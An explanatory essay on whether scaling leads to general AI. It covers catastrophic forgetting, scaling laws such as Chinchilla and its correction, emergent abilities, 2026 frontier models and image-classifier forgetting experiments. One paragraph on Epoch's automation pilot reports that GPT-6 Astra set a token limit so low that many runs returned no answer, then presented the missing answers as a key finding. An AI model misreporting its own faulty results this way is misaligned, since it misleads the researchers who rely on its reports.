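# Scaling as a route to general AI, and whether larger models still forget, stop learning or break down

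## The scaling view, the counterclaim and the terms needed to judge them

The scaling view is the position in artificial intelligence research that a simple learning system becomes generally capable and more dependable when its builders enlarge it by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the system), training data or training computation. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network that learns one thing and then another tends to forget the first, sometimes almost entirely. This is a problem for the scaling view, and studies conflict on whether making networks larger solves it.

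### Weights, training and loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neural networks as simplified models of the brain, in which large numbers of units stand in for neurons and weights measure how strongly the units connect. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, and the same weights help produce its answers to very different inputs.

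Training changes the weights in small steps. The network turns an input into an output, and a formula called the loss expresses the error in that output as a single number. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next examples. In symbols, the new weights are w − η∇L(w), where w is the current weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The loss is calculated only from the current examples, so nothing in the formula protects what the network learned earlier, which survives only if the changes happen not to disrupt it.

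A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and nine tenths gives 0.11. The loss is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on broad data such as text from the internet. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on narrower data, such as medical questions or examples of polite refusals. It uses the same update rule as pretraining and changes the same weights.

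### Two claims about scale, and an objection

The historical argument for the scaling view comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The writer Gwern Branwen went further in 2020, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. The "strong scaling hypothesis" in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Branwen contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one at a time before scaling each of them.

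Branwen's essay claims that scale yields general ability and, separately, that it yields robustness, meaning performance that holds up when inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary. He wrote that training on more and harder tasks creates "ever more human-like performance, generalization ...". He proposed one mechanism for both. A small network with little data can lower its loss by memorising sums or relying on surface patterns. With enough varied data, memorising every sum takes more capacity than learning to add, so the network learns the rule instead.

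This is a plausible account of ability but a less convincing one of robustness, because training can only penalise shortcuts that fail somewhere in the data, and an adversary looks for the others. Branwen also wrote that at sufficient scale "problems with simple neural networks vanish", which, taken literally, would include forgetting.

The counterclaim accepts the ability but denies that either claim implies recoverability, a guarantee that what later training damages can be restored. Konduru (2026) gives the most formal version in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*. The change made by fine-tuning is "structurally irreversible" if no general procedure can make the model behave like the original again without the original weights or retraining. Konduru attributes this to new goals and old abilities sharing one set of weights, and argues that better optimisation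 would not remove it. The number of weights plays no part in the argument. However, Konduru's lemma establishes only that exact restoration is "not guaranteed", which is a narrower claim than "structurally irreversible" suggests, and a saved copy of the original weights, called a checkpoint, avoids the problem entirely.

### Ones, twos and a model with two weights

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran the experiment that made the problem famous. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network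 got none of the old sums right. Performance worsened in the first rounds even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

A follow-up experiment compared the network with people at memorising arbitrary word pairs and then learning new partners for the same first words. According to the summary in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024), people showed some interference but kept most of the original pairs, while the network lost nearly all of them. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a family of related models. Adding hidden units, the nearest thing at the time to scaling parameters, did not cure it in either study. However, these were tiny networks that started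 from random weights, so the results are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

A model with two weights is enough to show how learning a new task can make a model forget an old one. The model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Its first task is to output 2 for the input (1,1). Gradient training from weights of (0,0) raises both equally and stops at (1,1), since 1 + 1 = 2. The second task is to output 0 for the input (1,0). The model outputs 1, so the error is 1. For squared error, the gradient is twice the error times the input, here (2,0), so training changes only the first weight, lowering it to 0. With weights of (0,1), the model gets the second task right, but its output for (1,1) has fallen from 2 to 1.

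The weights (0,2) would have satisfied both tasks, so the model had enough capacity for both. Training missed them because of where it started. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) notes that on linear problems like this one, gradient descent ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit the new task. Training started at (1,1), which is at distance 1 from (0,1) and √2 from (0,2), so it ended at (0,1).

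Alternating between the tasks does reach (0,2). A second pass over the first task moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5), and a second pass over the other moves them to (0, 1.5), where the old answer is 1.5. The next round brings it to 1.75, and every further round halves the remaining error. In the 1990s, the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues proposed this remedy for networks and called it interleaved learning, which McClelland describes as presenting new information repeatedly, mixed in with what the network already knows. It requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes language model developers retraining on everything the model has already learned plus the new material.

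Forgetting therefore comes from the training method, not from learning itself. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which follows the rules of probability exactly, adapts without forgetting. In the example above, such a learner would keep every pair of weights that sums to 2 after the first task, rather than settling on (1,1), and the second task would then single out (0,2). A network with billions of weights cannot track every possibility this way, so the proof is more useful as a standard of comparison than as a remedy. Sanati and colleagues also insist that a justified change of belief is not forgetting, so a test that counts every changed answer as damage can overstate forgetting.

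### Why size might help, and why it might not

The damage in the example occurred because the inputs (1,1) and (1,0) point partly in the same direction, so a correction along one shifts the answer on the other. For inputs of length one, correcting an error e on the new task shifts the old answer by exactly e times c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. When the inputs are at right angles, c is zero and the old answer does not change. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh et al., 2021) gives the counterpart for networks in general. After one small training step on a second task, the rise in the first task's loss depends on the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, so the step does little harm when the gradients are nearly at right angles.

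Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If we rotate the axes of a d-dimensional space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap c is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so the expected value of c² is 1/d. That is one half in two dimensions and one thousandth in a thousand dimensions, where a typical overlap is about 0.03. For a given error, the expected squared damage shrinks in the same proportion.

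*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) proves a version of this for two linear tasks, where the second is a random rotation of the first. If there are enough parameters relative to the examples and the noise, the drop in performance is small with high probability. Larger models benefit less from 1/d than their parameter counts might suggest, because d is the number of directions, not parameters. The number of parameters in a network's layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so a hundredfold increase in parameters, if it all goes into width, gives about ten times as many directions.

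The larger difficulty is that real tasks do not use random directions. A model that moves from novels to legal contracts needs the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary for both. Doan and colleagues show in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) that the risk of forgetting is high when the directions two tasks use overlap heavily.

Overlap alone does not determine how much a model forgets either, since two identical tasks overlap completely and the second leaves nothing to correct. To calculate forgetting between the extremes, Goldfarb and colleagues kept the answers the same and randomly rotated a fraction α of the input's dimensions, so that α = 0 gives identical tasks and α = 1 gives completely unrelated ones. When the model has vastly more parameters than the data require, the worst-case expected forgetting, scaled for the size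 of the data and of the original solution, is α²(1−α)².

A single example shows where the formula comes from. If the old and new inputs overlap by c, a model trained on the old one already gives a fraction c of the right answer on the new one. The remaining error is 1−c, and correcting it shifts the old answer by c(1−c). Rotating a fraction α makes c about 1−α, and squaring the shift gives the formula. The result is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and peaks at 1/16 when α = ½. With just enough parameters for one task, the loss at α = ½ is 1, so extra parameters can reduce it sixteenfold at most.

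All of this theory concerns linear models, or networks whose internal features barely change during training, unlike those of practical networks. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) calls the question of whether scaling alone can reduce forgetting "still open".

The case for scaling is stronger for data than for parameters. French reviews an early study by McRae and Hetherington, who pretrained networks on random samples from a domain with a strong internal structure and found that later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. New items resembled what the network already knew, so learning them required little change. Broad pretraining might do the same for a language model, at least where new material fits the old patterns.

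French traces both forgetting and generalisation to the single set of shared weights, which is why remedies for forgetting tend to have drawbacks. For example, networks that use fewer units for each item forget less, but in the work French surveys they also generalise worse. Researchers call the general problem the stability–plasticity trade-off. A system needs both stability, which is keeping what it has learned, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Stopping the two-weight model halfway through its second task, at (0.5, 1), leaves it wrong by 0.5 on both tasks. The weights (0, 2) do better, so the trade-off comes from the path that training takes.

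### What "irreversible" can mean

The word covers three different losses, and the simplest is that the old weights are gone. A model that starts at (5,1), which answers 6 on the input (1,1), also ends at (0,1) after training on the second task, so no one can tell from the final weights whether the old answer was 2 or 6. Konduru uses the word in this sense, which applies to models of any size. To measure how well a repair works, Konduru proposes a Recoverability Factor based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The factor is 1 minus the ratio of the divergence that remains after the repair to the divergence that fine-tuning caused. If fine-tuning moved a model's outputs by 0.8 nats and a repair left them 0.2 nats from the original, the factor is 0.75. Konduru gives its range as 0 to 1, but a repair that increased the divergence would make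 it negative.

Wrong answers do not prove that a network has lost an old ability. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a test from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, which teaches the lost material again and measures how long relearning takes. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases where the loss went deeper. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old material falls sharply when the training data change and then partly recovers without replay, the mixing of old data into the new. The result of a relearning test also depends on the material the model is given. A loss that looks permanent when the model gets only unrelated text may disappear when it gets a few of the original examples, so *Unlearning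 Isn't Deletion* (2025) treats the size of a loss and its reversibility as separate questions.

The most serious sense is the loss of the ability to learn, or plasticity. A network that has lost it may still answer old questions well but fail to learn new material within a fixed training budget, so a test of old knowledge would not detect the loss.

### Kinds of collapse

"Collapse" is no more precise. Critics of scaling use it for failures that have little in common beyond being large and, often, sudden.

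| What fails | What sets it off | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting) | Training on something new | Yes |
| The ability to learn (loss of plasticity) | Long training, or many tasks in turn | Yes |
| Answers or moves under attack (adversarial failure) | An input that an opponent has chosen | No |
| Accuracy on long problems | A task with more steps | No |
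| Quality and variety over generations (model collapse) | Training on the output of earlier models | Yes, in each generation |

A model whose weights stay fixed loses nothing when it fails. A program that blunders against a strange opening, for example, will play as usual an hour later. Such failures count against the claim that scale yields robustness, but the question of recovery doesn't arise. Forgetting and loss of plasticity test the counterclaim directly. Model collapse is harder to classify, because each generation may be a new network that never had the earlier one's knowledge. Sanati and colleagues nevertheless relate it to forgetting. They argue that a model training on its own output takes in no new information, so any change in its predictions must be a loss of what it had.

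## What scaling has delivered, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The modern case for scaling began as a prediction about loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that when only the number of parameters N limits a model, its loss follows the power law (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, so every doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, about 0.95. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size, and very different mixes of depth and width gave losses within a few percent of each other.

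The exponents are small. For optimally allocated training computation, the exponent is 0.050, so cutting the loss by a tenth takes about eight times as much computation, and halving it would take about a million times as much (2²⁰). But the trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, and a developer could use it to estimate a model's loss before training it.

OpenAI's GPT-3 tested the prediction with over a hundred times as many parameters as any model in the original experiments. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Because all eight used the same amount of data, comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of parameter count, although the larger models also used more computation. Even at the largest size, the loss was close to the extrapolated curve. *The AI Index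 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that average accuracy on 42 benchmarks also rose with size, and rose fastest when the prompt included a few solved examples. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks, but not on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to advise developers on how to scale models, but the advice turned out to be wrong. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, building larger and larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times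 for ten times the computation.

They trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which usually falls during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through a long run came from a model whose learning rate was still high. That loss was higher than it would have been under a schedule designed to end at that point. As a result, they underestimated how much a model can learn from a smaller dataset, and their advice favoured adding parameters over adding data. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

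To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

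Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

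For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94 nats. Ten times the parameters would multiply the parameter term by 10^−0.34, or 0.46, and lower the loss to 1.89. A further tenfold increase would lower it to 1.87. No number of parameters could take it below 1.85, because the data term would not change. Lowering the loss from 1.94 to 1.89 raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.1%.

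These constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They repeated the fit and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The first fit had averaged errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen for Chinchilla.

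| Model | Loss, first constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Limit of the formula (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold gains about 0.045 nats with either set of constants. The correction has a larger effect on the estimated room for improvement, reducing Chinchilla's distance from the limit from 0.25 nats to 0.16. The advice to scale parameters and tokens equally still holds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the recovery by another method and also supported equal scaling, but found the uncertainty to be over forty times wider than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

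### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A difference of a few hundredths of a nat in loss is little guide to which tasks a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

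Results on a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, support the scaling view. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens, each of which the model gets right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is p⁵. As p climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement looks sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, recounts an example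 from Schaeffer and his colleagues in which most of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared when they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that on six of their tasks the loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores were flat. But they pointed out that the lack of partial credit doesn't explain jumps on tasks where the model only picks a category. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that objection on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval. It scored models by the probability they gave to the right choice and by the squared error of their probabilities, both of which can change gradually. The sharp improvement remained, beginning once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

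Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition many times from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even on a continuous measure of error. If making a model larger mainly improves its odds of ending in the good cluster, a developer who trains only one model at each size will see a jump even though the odds rose smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

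This is a mixed result for the scaling view. Researchers can predict average loss, but they often can't predict when a particular ability will appear or, presumably, when a particular weakness will disappear.

### Doubts about pretraining, and two other uses for computation

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most associated with scaling, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him later calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying the field was now back to research "again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and said that scaling language models would never produce human-level AI.

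A slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the scaling laws failed. The Chinchilla formula implies that each equal improvement in loss takes several times more compute than the last, and that adding parameters helps less and less unless the supply of text grows with them. To a company paying for the next model, progress along a power law with a small exponent can look much like no progress. Complaints about disappointing products don't establish whether the loss stopped following the curve.

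Developers responded by using computation elsewhere, including for reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this method, a model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Transformer credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

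The other use was inference-time computation, which means doing more work on each question after training. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that, on mathematical word problems, this worked better than answering directly only in models of about 100 billion parameters, so at that time the method depended on model size. A developer can also sample several answers and take the most common. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time.

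OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, combined the two methods. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a competition exam for American high-school students with one attempt at each, against 12% for the older GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83% with no change to the weights. Both methods scale computation without requiring more parameters, but a developer pays for training once and for inference with every question.

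### The models of late 2026

Models were still improving in 2026, despite the doubts about pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-open mathematics problems. According to OpenAI, it also solved 72.6% of a set of computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. At least some of the improvement therefore came from something other than working longer on each task.

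It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from size, because GPT-6 Astra had both more computation and a different design. The newsletter Latent Space describes it as the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and also as "lightly looped", a term for networks that pass information through some of the same layers more than once.

Performance on ordinary professional work is less even. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the group's standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse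 existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same project, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A junior researcher could also set the limit too low, but would probably notice the problem before reporting the missing answers as a finding. Hong and colleagues also had to remove one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

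On freelance work, too, AI agents have improved quickly but still perform at a low level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rated an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent reached 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence for work at a computer and says its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

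### How much came from better algorithms

Chinchilla was partly an algorithmic advance, since it performed better than Gopher with roughly the same computation. The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of the gain, predicting a loss of 1.97 nats for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Matching Chinchilla with Gopher's 300 billion training tokens would have required about 2.2 trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as Gopher had.

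In a broader study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate is right, three years of better methods are worth about a 23-fold increase in computation. They still attributed most of the overall improvement to growth in computation.

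The contributions of computation and better algorithms are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the efficiency gain it could account for came from switching from an older kind of network to transformers, and that this advantage grows with computation. A better algorithm may therefore help a large model much more than a small one. Both studies also end in 2023, before reinforcement learning and inference-time computation became central, so neither can show how much each contributed to the models of 2026.

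People still appear to be better than models at finding such algorithms. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

### Supporters and critics in the light of 2026

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* has held up best, partly because it makes the most modest claim. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference-time computation are all general methods that improve with more computation, and the essay doesn't favour pretraining on human text over the alternatives. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for a company that plans to build intelligence from experience, without imitating human data.

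Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis was bolder, and its prediction about ability looks far better than most people expected in 2020. The mathematics results are about as sophisticated as any behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that larger networks are enough, because developers also added new stages of training. He also expected robustness to come with ability. That prediction looks worse, at least on Epoch's tasks, where a model capable of research-level mathematics misinterpreted its own faulty experiment.

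In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are only regularities that may stop holding, and that reliable reasoning requires combining networks with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules. The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against the idea that progress had stalled, but his complaint about reliability still has force. He can also point out that the programs that check answers during reinforcement learning are themselves symbolic, so the networks have not succeeded entirely on their own.

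In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at Cohere, argues that training computation has become a poor guide to performance, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. Chinchilla, which beat the larger Gopher, is an early example. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks suggests that benchmark scores can be a poor guide too, even though they are closer to real work than computation is. None of this shows that more computation has stopped helping, and Transformer reports that most leading researchers expect it to keep improving the best models in the near future.

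In *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models* (2025), Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argue from the small exponents that language models cannot practically become reliable enough for science. If error falls with the 0.1 power of some resource, cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times as much of that resource. The arithmetic is right for a quantity that follows such a law, but a model's error rate on a particular task can fall much faster than its average loss on text, as it clearly did with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-6 Astra.

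Much of the disagreement depends on whether answers are easy to check. In much of mathematics, a program can check them, so developers can train on the results, sample many attempts and discard the failures. This can turn an unreliable model into a reliable system. No program can easily check the design of an experiment or the choice of a report's main finding. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that call for judgement, where Marcus, Coveney and Succi would expect trouble.

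All of these results, from GPT-3's benchmark scores to Epoch's work tasks, come from models whose weights did not change during the test. A model could use the examples in its prompt or reason for an hour, but it would begin the next task with the same parameters. The scaling laws describe training runs that draw on one broad mixture of text throughout. They predict the loss a model reaches on that mixture, but not how that loss changes when someone later trains the model on something else.

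## Image classifiers taught two tasks in turn

The main early evidence that scale reduces forgetting comes from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained networks of eight sizes on one set of categories and then another, and measured how much accuracy they lost on the first. The largest network lost almost none. All eight are tiny by current standards (GPT-3 had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest), so the conditions under which size helped matter more now than the figures.

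### Split CIFAR-10 and the forgetting frontier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each of the eight networks first learned to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer (task A), and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (task B), with no task A pictures mixed in. Three were vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to patches of an image, and had 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters. The other five were ResNets, an older design that stacks many layers of image filters, and had 14 to 62.6 million parameters. The researchers had pretrained all eight on ImageNet21k, which holds about 14 million pictures in some 26,000 categories.

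A network that barely learns task B will also barely forget task A, so a single measurement of forgetting can mislead. Ramasesh and co-authors therefore tested each network at many points during task B, repeated the training with several learning rates, and plotted accuracy on task A against accuracy on task B for every test. The outer edge of these points is the forgetting frontier, which shows the best accuracy a network can reach on task B for each level of accuracy it keeps on task A.

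The frontier improved with size in both designs. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on task A while learning task B, and the largest, with about 15 times the parameters, lost less than half a percent. In earlier work, a ResNet18 without pretraining had lost close to 40%, or 5% with replay. The ResNet18 differed from the transformers in pretraining, size and design, so comparing the transformers with each other is a fairer way to measure the effect of size. The largest transformer also learned ten tasks in a row, each with ten categories from the related CIFAR-100 collection. It lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at most.

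Ramasesh and colleagues also fitted power laws to these improvements. For transformers, the average error over both tasks was proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.99 on pictures of flowers, but only −0.31 on photographs of house numbers. Ten times the parameters would therefore cut the error to about a tenth for flowers and about a half for house numbers. These exponents don't measure forgetting alone, because larger networks also learn each task better in the first place.

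### Matching the first task

The researchers tested whether larger networks forget less only because they start from a higher accuracy. They compared ResNets trained from scratch with pretrained ones whose training on task A they had cut short, so that both reached the same accuracy. The pretrained networks still forgot much less. Among the networks trained from scratch, size made no clear difference in how much they forgot.

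This control covers only ResNets, because transformers needed pretraining to do the task at all. Without pretraining, the 19.6-million-parameter transformer could not get above 75% accuracy on five categories, compared with more than 98% with pretraining. The five ResNets differ in depth but not in width, so the control shows only that adding layers doesn't help an unpretrained network.

The amount of pretraining data also affected forgetting, but less than one might expect. A transformer pretrained on a sixteenth of ImageNet21k lost only about 3% on task A. Longer pretraining reduced forgetting in every model tested, but other researchers later found the opposite with the language model OLMo-1B.

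### Overlapping representations

In an earlier paper, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) traced where in a network forgetting occurs. They trained networks on both tasks in turn, then restored some layers to their values from before task B. Restoring the layers nearest the output brought back much of the lost accuracy, while restoring those nearest the input did little.

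They then analysed a simplified network in which only the final weights change. Its output is Σ θ_μ g_μ(x), where the g_μ(x) are fixed features of the picture x and the θ_μ are trainable weights. One training step on a new picture x′ changes the output for an old picture x by −η Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f, where η is the learning rate, ∂L/∂f measures the error on the new picture, and Θ(x, x′) = Σ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′) is the overlap between the two pictures' features. Forgetting is worst when the tasks overlap only partly, as in the linear model of Goldfarb and colleagues.

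The 2022 paper used the same idea to compare whole categories. Let f_A be a table with one row of features for each picture in category A, and f_B the same for category B. The product Θ_AB = f_A f_Bᵀ then contains the overlap of every A picture with every B picture. The measure, called trace overlap, is

S_AB = Tr(Θ_AB Θ_ABᵀ) / √[Tr(Θ_AA Θ_AAᵀ) × Tr(Θ_BB Θ_BBᵀ)].

Each trace (Tr) is the sum of the squares of the entries in a table. S_AB therefore compares the overlaps between the two categories with the overlaps inside each. If every picture in a category had the same features, S_AB would be the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of features, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

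For a ResNet101, the average overlap between categories from different tasks was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. In the simple case of identical pictures, those values would mean angles of about 18 and 47 degrees. Like forgetting, the overlap fell as pretrained networks grew but showed no clear trend in ResNets trained from scratch.

Ramasesh and colleagues call this a partial explanation, but it may explain less than they suggest. In their theory, forgetting peaks at some intermediate overlap, and 0.466 is an intermediate value. Unless we know where the peak lies, we can't predict less forgetting just because overlap fell from 0.907 to 0.466.

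### Separate outputs and familiar pictures

The split CIFAR-10 test was easy in one important way, because each task had its own output layer, or head, and the tester selected the right one. The network never had to decide whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, because those categories belonged to different heads. Training on task B also could not alter the head for task A.

The researchers also ran a version with a single head. In the first task, the network sorted dolphins, apples, lamps, maple trees and bicycles into five broad groups. In the second, it sorted whales, oranges, televisions, willows and motorcycles into the same five groups. Pretraining and size again removed most of the forgetting. But the labels stayed the same, so this network didn't have to add new categories to old ones either.

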